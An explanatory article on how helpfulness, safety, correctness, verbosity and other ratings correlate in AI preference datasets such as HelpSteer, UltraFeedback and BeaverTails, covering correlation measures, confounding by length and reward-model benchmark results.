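# Correlations among helpfulness, safety, verbosity and other ratings in AI preference data

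## What multi-attribute preference data is and how its correlations are measured

In multi-attribute preference data, people or an AI model judge language-model responses to prompts on more than one attribute, such as helpfulness, correctness, verbosity and safety. Safety means how free a response is from harm, and some datasets call it harmlessness. Developers use the data to train reward models, which take a prompt and a response and return a single score or one score per attribute. They then use the scores to train an AI assistant.

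Correlations between the attributes matter for that training. If raters tend to find the most helpful responses the least safe, a developer who pushes for one will lose some of the other. If the two ratings are unrelated, the developer may be able to raise both. The papers behind the best-known datasets describe the relationship differently. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) says that helpfulness and harmlessness "often stand in opposition to each other". *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) refers to the "distinctive and independent nature" of the two. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) suspects a positive link, because reward models trained on its ratings did well on a safety test even though safety was not among the rated attributes. Both ratings may also mostly follow something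 else about a response, such as its length or whether it refuses the request.

### From prompts to ratings

Collecting preference data starts with a set of prompts, which may come from real users, paid writers or a language model. For safety data, many come from red-teaming, in which people try to provoke harmful output. One or more models then generate several responses to each prompt, usually with some randomness so that the responses differ, and judges evaluate them.

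Preference data can come from judges who compare replies. To build the HH-RLHF dataset, Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic had crowdworkers chat with a model and choose between two candidate replies at each turn. The crowdworkers picked the more helpful reply or, in the red-teaming task, the more harmful one. They could also indicate how strong their preference was. The researchers dropped every comparison at the weakest level of preference and treated the rest equally, so the dataset has no ties.

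Judges can also rate responses instead of comparing them. In *HelpSteer*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) had contractors score each response from 0 to 4 on five attributes, independently of the other responses to the same prompt. One attribute was verbosity, a judgement of how much detail a response contains, whereas length is a count of characters or tokens. They chose ratings partly because of cost, since the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of responses (four responses make six pairs, ten make 45), while the number of ratings grows in proportion to the number of responses. *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) used OpenAI's GPT-4 instead of human judges. GPT-4 scored four responses to the same instruction side by side, from 1 to 5 on each of four attributes, and wrote a rationale for every score.

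Ratings of two responses can easily be converted into a comparison by preferring the one with the higher score, but this discards the size of the gap and gives no preference when the scores are equal. Equal scores are common. When Wang and colleagues turned the HelpSteer2 training set into pairs by helpfulness and discarded the ties, 7,221 of roughly 10,100 pairs remained. A popular version of UltraFeedback loses more information. *Helpful or Safe?* describes how it collapses the four scores into a single label, chosen or rejected, which makes it impossible to compute correlations between attributes from that version.

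### The main datasets

Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024) built a sibling dataset to BeaverTails in *PKU-SafeRLHF*, with more prompts (about 44,600 against 16,851) but fewer compared response pairs (about 166,800 against 361,903). *ResponseRank* (2025) describes MultiPref, a set of 10,461 response pairs with four independent annotations each.

| Dataset | Source | Judges | Prompts | Attributes | Safety? |
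|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Bai and colleagues | Crowdworkers | Open-ended requests; separate red-teaming chats | Helpfulness or harmlessness | Yes, but never on the same pair as helpfulness |
| HelpSteer | Wang and colleagues | About 200 US contractors | Contractor-written and template-based, many with a reference text | Helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity | No |
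| HelpSteer2 | Wang and colleagues | About 1,000 US contractors, three or more per response | Over 95% from chats that ChatGPT users shared | Same five | No |
| UltraFeedback | Cui and colleagues | GPT-4 | 63,967 instructions from six public datasets | Instruction following, truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness | No |
| BeaverTails | Ji and colleagues | Over 70 crowdworkers | Red-team questions | Helpfulness, harmlessness | Yes |
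| PKU-SafeRLHF | Ji and colleagues | 28 annotators together with AI | Mostly model-written, by harm category | Helpfulness, harmlessness | Yes |
| MultiPref | *ResponseRank* | Two experts and two crowdworkers per pair | 5,323 unique prompts | Helpfulness, truthfulness, harmlessness | Yes |

Researchers still treat PKU-SafeRLHF, UltraFeedback and HelpSteer as standard datasets. *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* (Vu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses them as its cases with two, four and five attributes, respectively.

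The last column shows what limits each dataset. HelpSteer and UltraFeedback have no safety rating, so neither can be used alone to measure the correlation between safety and helpfulness. HelpSteer2 annotators were asked to flag unsafe content, but not to give it a graded safety score. HH-RLHF covers both attributes, but on different conversations, so an analyst who wants a correlation has to train one reward model on each subset and score the same responses with both. The result measures the models rather than the raters. Only BeaverTails, PKU-SafeRLHF and MultiPref have both judgements on the same pair of responses, and the first two consist largely of prompts about harmful subjects.

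Some preference datasets record only one attribute. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), three to five annotators per sample graded how much better one response was than the other.

### How a reward model learns from the judgements

Comparisons give no scores, so a reward model has to infer them. The usual tool is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons. It supposes that every response *y* to a prompt *x* has a hidden score *r*(*x*, *y*) and that the gap between two scores fixes the chance that a judge prefers one response to the other:

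$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

When two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Training minimises the average of −log *P*(winner beats loser), which makes the judges' choices as probable as possible under the model. When Bai and colleagues checked the formula against held-out comparisons, the accuracy of a model trained only on helpfulness data closely matched the predicted percentages, while a model trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data was slightly under-confident.

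A model can learn to predict ratings directly, without inferring a hidden score. Wang and colleagues took a language model and added a layer that turns its internal representation of the finished response into five outputs, one for each HelpSteer2 attribute. They then minimised the mean squared error between these outputs and the human ratings. Each output is called a reward head.

The choice between the two methods affects any later correlation. A Bradley-Terry model is trained only on differences between responses to the same prompt. Wang and colleagues point out that adding a quantity *f*(*x*) that depends only on the prompt to all of the model's scores would not change any predicted preference. A response that scores 4 on one prompt may therefore be no better than a response that scores 2 on another. If an analyst pools Bradley-Terry scores for helpfulness and safety from thousands of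 prompts and correlates them, part of the result may come from these arbitrary offsets. Regression scores do not have this problem, because the rating scale fixes their level.

Some safety models have a fixed zero point. Ji and colleagues trained a cost model on BeaverTails using the pairwise term plus a second term that pushes the cost above zero for responses labelled unsafe and below zero for those labelled safe. Because a higher cost means a more harmful response, an analyst has to flip the sign of the score before comparing it with a safety rating.

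### The measures and how they convert

Pearson's correlation, *r*, measures how closely two sets of ratings follow a straight line. Its numerator is the sum, over all responses, of the product of the two ratings' differences from their own averages. Its denominator is the square root of the product of the two sums of squared differences. *r* ranges from −1 to +1. Spearman's correlation is Pearson's applied to ranks instead of ratings, so it measures how consistently one attribute rises or falls as the other rises, even if the relationship is not a straight line.

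Kendall's tau is calculated from pairs of responses. A pair is concordant if both attributes favour the same response and discordant if they favour different ones. Tau is the number of concordant pairs minus the number of discordant pairs, divided by the total number of pairs. The agreement rate is the share of pairs that are concordant, and the conflict ratio for two attributes is the share that are discordant. Li, Zhang and colleagues (*Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality*, 2025) and Vu and colleagues count a pair as a conflict when any two attributes assign it different labels.

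When there are no ties, these are one measure under three names. Write *a* for the agreement rate. The discordant share is then 1 − *a*, and

$$\tau = a - (1 - a) = 2a - 1$$

Tau equals 1 − 2*c*, where *c* = 1 − *a* is the conflict ratio. A conflict ratio of 50% means no association, because two unrelated attributes would disagree on half of all pairs. Li and colleagues found a ratio of 53.83% for helpfulness and harmlessness in a subset of BeaverTails and took it as a sign that the two conflict strongly, but it converts to a tau of only −0.08.

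The conflict ratio expected from unrelated attributes rises with the number of attributes, because each one adds another chance to disagree. The chance that *K* unrelated attributes all favour the same response is 2 × (1/2)^*K*, so the expected conflict ratio is 75% for three attributes and about 94% for five. By that standard, the 17.94% that Li and colleagues found across HelpSteer's five attributes indicates strong agreement.

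Tau is usually closer to zero than Pearson's or Spearman's correlation for the same data. For ratings that follow a two-dimensional normal distribution, tau equals (2/π) times the arcsine of *r*, so a Pearson correlation of 0.5 corresponds to a tau of 0.33. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026) reports an agreement rate of 26.1% between a helpfulness reward model and a harmlessness reward model, which converts to a tau of −0.48, and a Spearman correlation of −0.657 for the same pair. Because the two measures are on different scales, a Spearman correlation of −0.66 in one paper and a tau of −0.48 in another are not evidence that the second dataset has the weaker conflict.

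The conversion from conflict ratio to tau, 1 − 2*c*, fails when some pairs are tied. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) reports 5,162 comparisons of medical answers in which clinicians chose an answer and also scored both answers for safety. The chosen answer scored worse on safety in 4.0% of cases and no better in 46.0%, so the two answers tied in 42% and the chosen answer scored safer in 54%. Plugging the 4% into 1 − 2*c* gives 0.92. Tau as defined above gives 0.54 − 0.04 = 0.50, because tied pairs stay in the denominator. Tau-b, a common correction for ties, gives 0.66, and leaving out the ties gives 0.86. A published conflict ratio is hard to interpret without knowing how many pairs were tied and how the researchers handled them.

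### A worked example

The choice of responses to compare can affect the correlation even more than the choice of formula. In an invented example, three responses answer a request for a weekly meal plan, three answer a question about which cleaning products are dangerous to mix, and all six have ratings from 0 to 10.

| Response | Prompt | Length in words | Helpfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
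| A1 | Meal plan | 100 | 7 | 9 |
| A2 | Meal plan | 200 | 5 | 8 |
| A3 | Meal plan | 300 | 9 | 7 |
| B1 | Cleaning products | 100 | 3 | 7 |
| B2 | Cleaning products | 200 | 4 | 3 |
| B3 | Cleaning products | 300 | 5 | 5 |

A pooled correlation treats the six responses as one group. The average ratings are 5.5 for helpfulness and 6.5 for safety. The products of the differences from these averages add up to 9.5, and the squared differences add up to 23.5 for each attribute, so *r* = 9.5 / 23.5 = +0.40, and more helpful responses appear safer.

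A within-prompt correlation compares responses only with others to the same prompt. The meal-plan responses average 7 for helpfulness and 8 for safety, and the cleaning-product responses average 4 and 5. The products of the helpfulness and safety deviations from these averages add up to −4, and the squared deviations add up to 10 for each attribute, so *r* = −4 / 10 = −0.40. The pooled correlation was positive because the meal-plan prompt drew higher ratings on both attributes, which is a difference between the prompts. An assistant has to answer whatever prompt it receives, so the within-prompt correlation is the relevant one for judging whether safer answers are less helpful. Counting pairs also gives a negative correlation. The two attributes agree on two of the six within-prompt pairs and conflict on four, so the conflict ratio is 67% and tau is −0.33.

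A partial correlation asks what remains after a third variable is held fixed. Here the third variable is length. With *h*, *s* and *l* for helpfulness, safety and length, the formula is

$$r_{hs \cdot l} = \frac{r_{hs} - r_{hl}\, r_{sl}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{hl}^2)(1 - r_{sl}^2)}}$$

Within prompts, length correlates at +0.63 with helpfulness and −0.63 with safety. Each extra hundred words goes with one more point of helpfulness and one fewer of safety. The product of these two correlations is −0.40, which equals the correlation between helpfulness and safety, so the partial correlation controlling for length is zero. These ratings would therefore show no linear conflict among responses of equal length.

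The order of the steps also matters. Holding length fixed without first separating the prompts gives +0.69. The same six responses can therefore give correlations of +0.40, −0.40, 0 or +0.69, each correct for a different question.

Real data can show a gap of this kind when researchers average ratings by model instead of by prompt. In *Putting HUMANS first* (2026), the correlation between users' overall satisfaction and their rating of how well the system understood them was 0.669 across 776 conversations and 0.949 across the averages of the seven models. The higher figure compares models, so it is little help in predicting which of two responses from one model a user would prefer.

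### What the three answers would look like

If responses rated safer tended to be rated less helpful, the within-prompt correlation between the two ratings would be negative, and it would stay clearly negative after controlling for length and similar features. The conflict ratio would also be well above 50% (a ratio of 75% corresponds to a tau of −0.5).

If two attributes were independent, their within-prompt correlation would be near zero, their conflict ratio would be near 50%, and holding length constant would change little. A near-zero correlation alone is weak evidence of independence, because noisy ratings pull any correlation towards zero and a third variable can cancel a real relation as well as create a false one.

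A confounded relation would resemble the invented data, with a sizeable raw correlation that shrinks when the analyst holds the third variable constant. The raw correlation could equally be positive, for instance if raters give long, careful-looking answers higher scores on both attributes.

Choosing which variables to hold fixed is partly a matter of interpretation. Length is incidental when one answer only pads out another. But a response may be short because it declines a dangerous request, in which case its low helpfulness and high safety are the trade-off being studied. Controlling for length would remove some of that trade-off, so a partial correlation of zero between helpfulness and safety is inconclusive until someone checks why the short responses are short.

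## Human ratings of helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity in HelpSteer

HelpSteer and HelpSteer2 have no graded safety score, but their ratings indicate what annotators mean by a helpful response and how much helpfulness overlaps with accuracy, clarity and length.

### The five scales

The annotation guidelines describe every score from 0 to 4 in words.

| Attribute | Score of 0 | Score of 4 |
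|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Misses the essence of what the user wanted | Fully in the spirit of the request |
| Correctness | Completely wrong, or does the wrong task | Accurate, with no necessary detail missing |
| Coherence | Incomprehensible | Clear and self-consistent throughout |
| Complexity | Language a child could follow | The specialist vocabulary of an expert |
| Verbosity | As short as possible | Particularly lengthy for the request |

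Helpfulness, correctness and coherence measure quality, so 4 is the best score. Complexity and verbosity describe style and have no best score. Annotators judge verbosity against the length a user would expect, so a full explanation in reply to a yes-or-no question counts as verbose.

Helpfulness and correctness overlap by definition. The HelpSteer2 guidelines describe helpfulness as an "overall quality rating", so it should include correctness. Correctness covers completeness as well as factual accuracy. In one worked example that Wang and colleagues gave HelpSteer annotators, the task is to summarize a passage about blue light in two sentences, and the response only copies the passage's first sentence. Nothing in the copied sentence is false, but the scores in the example are 1 for correctness, 0 for helpfulness and 4 for coherence.

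### From one annotator to at least three

HelpSteer contains 37,120 responses, all written by the same 43-billion-parameter model and each scored by one annotator. For HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues gathered 21,362 responses, two per prompt, from several generations of in-house models, the open-weight model Mixtral and human writers. At least three annotators each rated both responses to a prompt in succession, so that clear differences in quality would show clearly in the scores.

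If the three annotators differed by more than two points on helpfulness, two more annotators scored the response, and the researchers kept the three sets of scores that agreed most. They then dropped any prompt where the helpfulness scores still differed by more than two points. This filtering and checks by the annotation company, Scale AI, excluded about half of all annotations.

The researchers measured agreement with quadratic-weighted Cohen's kappa. Kappa is 0 when annotators agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly, and this version penalises large disagreements much more than small ones.

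| Stage | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First annotations | 0.465 | 0.472 | 0.169 | 0.293 | 0.342 |
| After improvements to the process | 0.706 | 0.715 | 0.387 | 0.416 | 0.536 |
| After the final filter | 0.791 | 0.793 | 0.428 | 0.427 | 0.548 |

Part of this rise comes from selection, because discarding conflicting scores necessarily raises agreement. The final filter used only the helpfulness scores, yet it raised kappa almost as much for correctness (by 0.078) as for helpfulness (by 0.085). It raised kappa by only about 0.01 for complexity and verbosity. Annotators who disagreed sharply about whether a response was helpful therefore tended to disagree about whether it was correct.

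### Correlations with helpfulness

The table below gives each attribute's pooled Pearson correlation with helpfulness in the two datasets. The last column is a calculation that tests one explanation for the changes.

| Attribute | HelpSteer | HelpSteer2 | Expected in HelpSteer2 if only the attribute's spread had changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
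| Complexity | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| Response length in characters | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.44 |

A correlation depends on how much the ratings vary as well as on how the attributes are related. If nearly every response is coherent, coherence cannot explain much about which responses are helpful. Statisticians call this restriction of range. If *u* is the attribute's new standard deviation divided by its old one, the expected correlation is

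$$r_{\text{new}} = \frac{u \, r_{\text{old}}}{\sqrt{1 + r_{\text{old}}^2 (u^2 - 1)}}$$

The formula assumes that one extra point on the attribute still goes with the same difference in helpfulness, and that everything else affecting helpfulness varies as much as before.

**Coherence.** Wang and colleagues attribute the lower correlation between coherence and helpfulness in HelpSteer2 to restriction of range, since coherence scores there averaged 3.64 out of 4. The standard deviation of coherence fell from 0.77 to 0.65, but this accounts for only about half of the drop. The rest arose because helpfulness scores varied more for other reasons, so coherence explained a smaller share of their variation. Annotators did not care less about coherence, since one extra point of it went with 0.81 more points of helpfulness in HelpSteer and 0.97 in HelpSteer2.

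The pattern is similar for complexity. The narrower spread accounts for more than half of the small drop in correlation, and one extra point of complexity went with slightly more helpfulness than before (0.33 points, up from 0.28). These figures do not support Wang and colleagues' interpretation of the lower correlation as a sign that complexity influenced annotators less.

The standard deviation of the correctness ratings rose from 0.99 to 1.27, which accounts for about half of the rise in correlation from 0.85 to 0.94. A more varied set of response writers and rating responses in sequence could both have increased the spread. Wang and colleagues suggest that factual accuracy matters more once nearly all responses are coherent. Averaging three annotators' ratings would also raise the correlation by removing some of the noise.

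**Verbosity and length.** A change in spread cannot explain these drops. The correlation between length and helpfulness fell by more than half in HelpSteer2, even though response lengths varied two and a half times as much, which should have raised it. An extra 500 characters was associated with 0.22 more points of helpfulness in HelpSteer and only 0.05 in HelpSteer2.

### Why verbosity mattered less in HelpSteer2

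Better instructions are one possible reason. The verbosity scale hardly changed, but after scoring two responses, HelpSteer2 annotators also chose the one they preferred and explained why. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) published these choices in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, along with the guidelines, which required annotators to penalise unnecessary verbosity and to pick the shorter response if two were otherwise tied. Annotators who had this in mind may have given less credit for length when scoring helpfulness.

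The average response length also tripled, from 497 to 1,493 characters, and the average verbosity score rose from 1.53 to 2.00, the point on the scale labelled "average length". Extra detail probably helps a terse answer more than one that is already long enough. If helpfulness rises with verbosity up to a point and then falls, a dataset with responses on both sides of the peak can show a correlation near zero between the two ratings even though verbosity affects helpfulness.

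The way the researchers generated responses may also have contributed. They produced some with a model that writes responses to match requested attribute scores, and chose those scores at random to vary the style. Verbosity would have been less connected with quality than usual in these responses. Wang and colleagues do not report how many responses they made this way.

Annotators sometimes considered verbosity, despite the correlation of 0.06. When Wang, Bukharin and colleagues had a language model classify the annotators' written explanations, 23.6% discussed verbosity, compared with 61.4% for correctness and 8.0% for complexity. Annotators probably praised brevity in some cases and detail in others, which would partly cancel out in a single correlation.

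### Are helpfulness and correctness still two attributes?

Helpfulness and correctness correlate at 0.94 in HelpSteer2, which means they share 89% of their variance. If kappa is treated as a correlation between two annotators, the Spearman-Brown formula predicts that the average helpfulness scores from two separate panels of three would correlate at about 0.92. Helpfulness is therefore as closely correlated with correctness as it would be with a second measurement of helpfulness. This can happen because the same people gave both scores, so a halo effect or a misreading of the prompt would move both in the same direction.

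The helpfulness and correctness ratings in the original HelpSteer had a correlation of 0.85, but they still contained some separate information. Wang and colleagues trained a language model to write responses that matched requested attribute scores, then repeated the training with one attribute left out each time. Leaving out correctness lowered the model's score on TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy, from 0.561 to 0.547, while leaving out helpfulness raised it to 0.575. The model's score on MT-Bench, a general test of helpfulness that GPT-4 grades out of 10, fell in both cases, from 7.54 to 6.92 without correctness and to 7.17 without helpfulness. The TruthfulQA changes are small, but they go in opposite directions, which would be surprising if the two ratings were interchangeable.

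Training a reward model on all five HelpSteer2 attributes made it no more accurate than training it on helpfulness alone. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues trained both models and tested them on RewardBench, a benchmark that measures how often a reward model gives the better of two responses the higher score. The helpfulness-only model scored 93.0% and the five-attribute model 92.4%.

The helpfulness rating in HelpSteer2 is close to an overall rating of the response. Across pairs of responses to the same prompt, the difference in helpfulness scores correlated at 0.90 with how strongly annotators preferred one response over the other. However, annotators still consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness scores.

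### The correlations that the papers leave out

The HelpSteer and HelpSteer2 papers give correlations only with helpfulness, not among the other four attributes, so there is no published figure for the correlation between complexity and verbosity.

A regression in the HelpSteer paper narrows down some of the missing correlations. Correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity together explained 73.0% of the variance in helpfulness. Correctness alone explains 72.7% (the square of its 0.8525 correlation with helpfulness), so the other three attributes added only 0.3 percentage points. The correlation between correctness and coherence must therefore lie between about 0.69 and 0.79, and the correlation between correctness and verbosity between about 0.23 and 0.37. With correctness held fixed, the partial correlation between verbosity and helpfulness is at most about 0.12 in either direction.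 Longer responses in HelpSteer thus seem to have scored higher on helpfulness mainly because annotators also found them more correct, which on this scale includes being more complete.

The correlation between complexity and verbosity cannot be narrowed down in this way, but there is an indirect clue. When Wang and colleagues combined the five outputs of a HelpSteer2 reward model into one score, the best weights they found were +0.55 for complexity and −0.4 for verbosity. Weights with opposite signs often appear when two attributes overlap, because one cancels part of the other, but they could also mean that the benchmark favours concise, sophisticated answers. Both datasets are public, so anyone could calculate the correlation directly.

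The HelpSteer paper also reports two correlations for Open Assistant, a crowdsourced dataset whose volunteers rated responses for quality, creativity and humour. Quality, the label closest to helpfulness, correlated at 0.34 with creativity and at −0.10 with humour. Wang and colleagues argue that these traits can help in a story and hurt in formal business writing. If so, a correlation pooled across both kinds of writing would average the opposing effects. They also used Open Assistant's toxicity labels in training but did not report how toxicity correlated with quality.

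### HelpSteer3 and later analyses

Annotators for *HelpSteer3-Preference* scored the same five attributes, now from 1 to 5, before choosing between two responses. The dataset consists of 40,476 comparisons rather than attribute ratings. The guidelines define helpfulness as a rating that "accounts for all other axes" and base the strength of a preference on the difference in helpfulness. Under these guidelines, verbosity and complexity should normally have no direct effect on the choice. Any correlation between these preferences and the five attributes would partly reflect whether annotators followed instructions.

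The researchers used keyword counts from the annotators' explanations in place of correlations. Words related to correctness appeared in 49.4% of explanations, coherence in 49.5%, verbosity in 31.2% and complexity in 9.2%. Annotators mentioned verbosity more often for coding tasks (38.0%), where the guidelines asked them to check whether the code had enough comments.

*PersonaFeedback* (2025) reports a later correlation analysis that uses a reward model's predicted scores for the five HelpSteer2 attributes instead of human ratings. Human annotators chose the response that better suited a particular user, and their choices correlated little with any of the five predicted scores. But in the easier comparisons, which often paired a personalised response with a general one, the chosen response usually had the higher predicted verbosity.

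### Whether helpfulness ratings contain safety

In HelpSteer2, a response failed the pass-or-fail safety check if it contained harmful content, promoted illegal activity, used profanity or perpetuated stereotypes. In one example from the guidelines, a response tells a person asking about eczema that their body and soul may be "tainted". It fails the safety check and scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for correctness, so annotators saw at least one response that was both unsafe and unhelpful.

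The researchers then excluded unsafe content from the dataset. This is an extreme restriction of range, because if every remaining response is safe, safety cannot correlate with any other rating. The evidence for a link comes from RewardBench, whose Safety category tests whether a reward model scores a refusal above a compliant answer when the request is unsafe. Wang and colleagues trained reward models on four datasets, starting from the same Llama 3 70B base model each time.

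| Training data | Safety | Chat | Chat-Hard | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 56.8% | 93.3% | 59.7% | 54.9% |
| HelpSteer2 | 92.8% | 91.3% | 80.3% | 90.7% |
| HH-RLHF | 81.2% | 94.4% | 54.6% | 65.6% |
| Open Assistant | 76.0% | 91.3% | 59.2% | 89.9% |

The model trained on HelpSteer2 beat the one trained on HH-RLHF, even though HH-RLHF includes comparisons for harmlessness. Based on this result, Wang and colleagues suspect a positive link between helpfulness and safety.

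HelpSteer2 seems to have produced a better reward model in general than HelpSteer did, perhaps because its ratings were less noisy and its responses more varied. The Reasoning score rose by 35.8 percentage points, almost exactly as much as the Safety score (36.0), even though Reasoning tests mathematics and code and the researchers had filtered out prompts containing code. HelpSteer used nearly the same definition of helpfulness, but its model scored close to 50% on Safety, the result expected from guessing, so helpfulness ratings alone don't guarantee a good Safety score.

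The 92.8% also depends on how the researchers combined the five outputs. They chose the weights that worked best on RewardBench, and the negative weight on verbosity may favour refusals, which tend to be short. The helpfulness-only model from Wang, Bukharin and colleagues needs no such weights, and it scored 94.6% on Safety. But they started from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained to follow instructions and decline harmful requests. Used as a judge before any reward training, that model scored 82.8% on Safety.

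HelpSteer3 shows how much the starting model can contribute. *HelpSteer3-Preference* reports reward models trained on separate parts of the dataset, all starting from a similar instruction-trained Llama model and using no unsafe prompts. On the Safety category of another benchmark, RM-Bench, the model trained only on science and mathematics comparisons scored 94.3%, and the one trained only on code scored 89.8%. Preferences between code samples contain little information about when to refuse a dangerous request, so most of that ability probably came from the starting model. The Llama 3 base model behind the 92.8% had not had the same training, so the HelpSteer2 ratings may have contributed more to that score. Separating their contribution from the general improvement would require unsafe responses with helpfulness scores, but the researchers removed those responses.

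## AI ratings of instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness in UltraFeedback

The people who rated HelpSteer2 gave helpfulness and correctness almost the same scores. UltraFeedback's scores might differ more between attributes, because GPT-4 rated each attribute in a separate prompt. Cui and colleagues deliberately added no safety-related conversations, and the dataset has no safety rating, so it cannot by itself show a conflict between helpfulness and safety. It is relevant to whether an AI judge that gives four scores is making four judgements or repeating one overall impression.

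### How GPT-4 rated the responses

For each instruction, Cui and colleagues drew four models at random from a pool of 17, which ranged from GPT-4 to much weaker models such as Pythia-12B. Each model received a randomly chosen system prompt with a principle to follow, such as admitting uncertainty or never making up facts. This produced 255,864 responses.

The four attributes, or "aspects", have overlapping definitions. Instruction following means meeting the task's requirements. Truthfulness means staying grounded in the instruction and real-world knowledge. Honesty means expressing uncertainty where the model lacks knowledge, and helpfulness means giving useful and correct answers. A confident false answer should therefore lose points on truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, even if the judge considers each one separately.

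Each rating prompt to GPT-4 contained the instruction, all four responses and a scoring guide for a single aspect. For instruction following, GPT-4 had to consider the goal of the task and any restrictions on style, format or method.

| Score | Label | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Irrelevant | No alignment with the instruction |
| 2 | Partial focus | Addresses one part, and poorly |
| 3 | Partial compliance | Meets the goal or the restrictions but not both, or deviates slightly on both |
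| 4 | Almost there | Minor deviations |
| 5 | Comprehensive compliance | Meets every requirement |

GPT-4 seems to have rewarded detail in the example that the researchers published, although detail is not a criterion in this guide. A user asked when to take vitamin D supplements, and the four responses were about 50, 100, 190 and 280 words long. Their scores for instruction following were 3, 4, 5 and 5, and GPT-4's rationales for the two lower scores mention missing detail. This is only one example, but it suggests how length could affect a score meant to measure instruction following.

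### From four scores to one preference

Cui and colleagues averaged each response's four scores and treated the response with the higher average as preferred. They used the difference between the two averages as a margin when training their reward model, UltraRM, so that it learned to give two responses more widely separated scores when their averages were further apart.

An average can hide a serious fault. A response that scores 5 on three aspects and 2 on truthfulness averages 4.25, so it ranks above a response that scores 4 on all four aspects.

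Averaging also gives most weight to whatever the aspects have in common. If four aspects had equal variance and were uncorrelated, their average would correlate at 0.5 with each of them. If every pair correlated at 0.7, that figure would rise to 0.88. Averaging reduces errors that differ between aspects but not errors they share, so a halo effect would carry over into the preference label.

GPT-4 also gave each response an overall score from 1 to 10 in a separate prompt, which allows a rough test of how much rating the four aspects separately helps predict human choices. The researchers trained one version of UltraRM on the averaged aspect scores and another on the overall scores, adding the same three human preference datasets to both. Across four test sets, the version trained on aspect scores predicted human choices correctly 71.0% of the time, and the version trained on overall scores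 69.9%.

Most of the difference came from WebGPT, a set of comparisons between answers to questions, where the accuracies were 65.2% and 62.0%. WebGPT was also the only test set with no related data in the training mix, so it is probably the most informative of the four. But GPT-4 was given four responses together when rating aspects and one at a time when giving overall scores, and Cui and colleagues note that rating them together may have made its standards more consistent. The three-point gain could come from rating aspects separately or from rating the responses together.

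### What is known about the correlations

Cui and colleagues do not report correlations among the four aspects or between any aspect and length. They charted the average score of each of the 17 models on each aspect. The GPT models scored highest on every aspect, and larger models generally beat smaller ones. Llama 2 Chat models were a partial exception, with higher scores on honesty, which the researchers attribute to the models' training on human preferences.

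The chart suggests that models rated higher on one aspect also tend to be rated higher on the others, but model averages can correlate far more strongly than ratings of individual responses. The wide range of models would also produce positive correlations without any halo effect, because a strong model is likely to be better than a weak one at both following instructions and getting facts right. Comparing only responses to the same prompt would not remove this influence, because the four responses to each prompt came from four different models. An analyst would also have to subtract each model's average rating on each aspect.

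The system prompts may have had the opposite effect, since a model told to express doubt may score higher on honesty and lower on helpfulness. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the dataset with newer models. They dropped a principle that asked models to state their confidence as a percentage because they were concerned that the judge would give artificially low scores to responses that expressed doubt.

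Their work also shows a problem with correlating AI ratings of this kind. They had the open-weight model Qwen 3 235B rate responses on the same four aspects, with a separate prompt for each response and aspect. The model tended to give high scores, and the average for a randomly selected response was about 4.04 out of 5. When scores were whole numbers, 14.7% of response pairs had the same overall average.

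To recover finer distinctions, Melikidze and colleagues averaged the scores from 1 to 5, weighting each by the probability the judge assigned to it. This removed the ties only when the judge did not reason before scoring. When it reasoned first, it put all its probability on one score for each aspect of both responses in 88.4% of prompts. GPT-4 wrote a rationale for each UltraFeedback score, so its whole-number scores may be similarly coarse. Scores bunched near the top of a scale usually weaken correlations, so a low correlation between two UltraFeedback aspects would not show that GPT-4 had distinguished them well.

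There is even less evidence about length. Cui and colleagues warn that AI judges can favour longer responses. They included models of different sizes from the same family so that a family's style would appear in both good and bad responses. They give only one case as evidence that UltraRM does not rely on length, in which it gave a shorter, correct explanation of a Python symbol a higher reward (0.42) than a longer, flawed one (−0.10). Developers of a later reward model used UltraFeedback responses when removing the influence of verbosity from its heads.

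### Telling a halo effect from real overlap

A halo effect occurs when a rater's overall impression of a response raises or lowers its score on every attribute. Edward Thorndike documented it in human ratings in 1920. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites this work as a reason to have AI judges consider one criterion at a time.

If the correlation between two attributes falls when the judge rates each in a separate prompt, rating them together caused some of it. Sunkavalli (2026) tested this in *LLM Judges as Raters* with Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam. In the main study, twelve models scored 977 essays, giving all five sub-scores for an essay in a single call.

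The raw correlations between a judge's sub-scores ranged from 0.48 to 0.79, but good writers tend to do well on every criterion. Sunkavalli therefore fitted a statistical model that predicts each sub-score from the quality of the essay, the severity of the judge and the difficulty of the criterion. The correlation between the model's prediction errors on different criteria, called the residual halo, averaged 0.26 and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49, so most of the raw correlation was not evidence of a halo.

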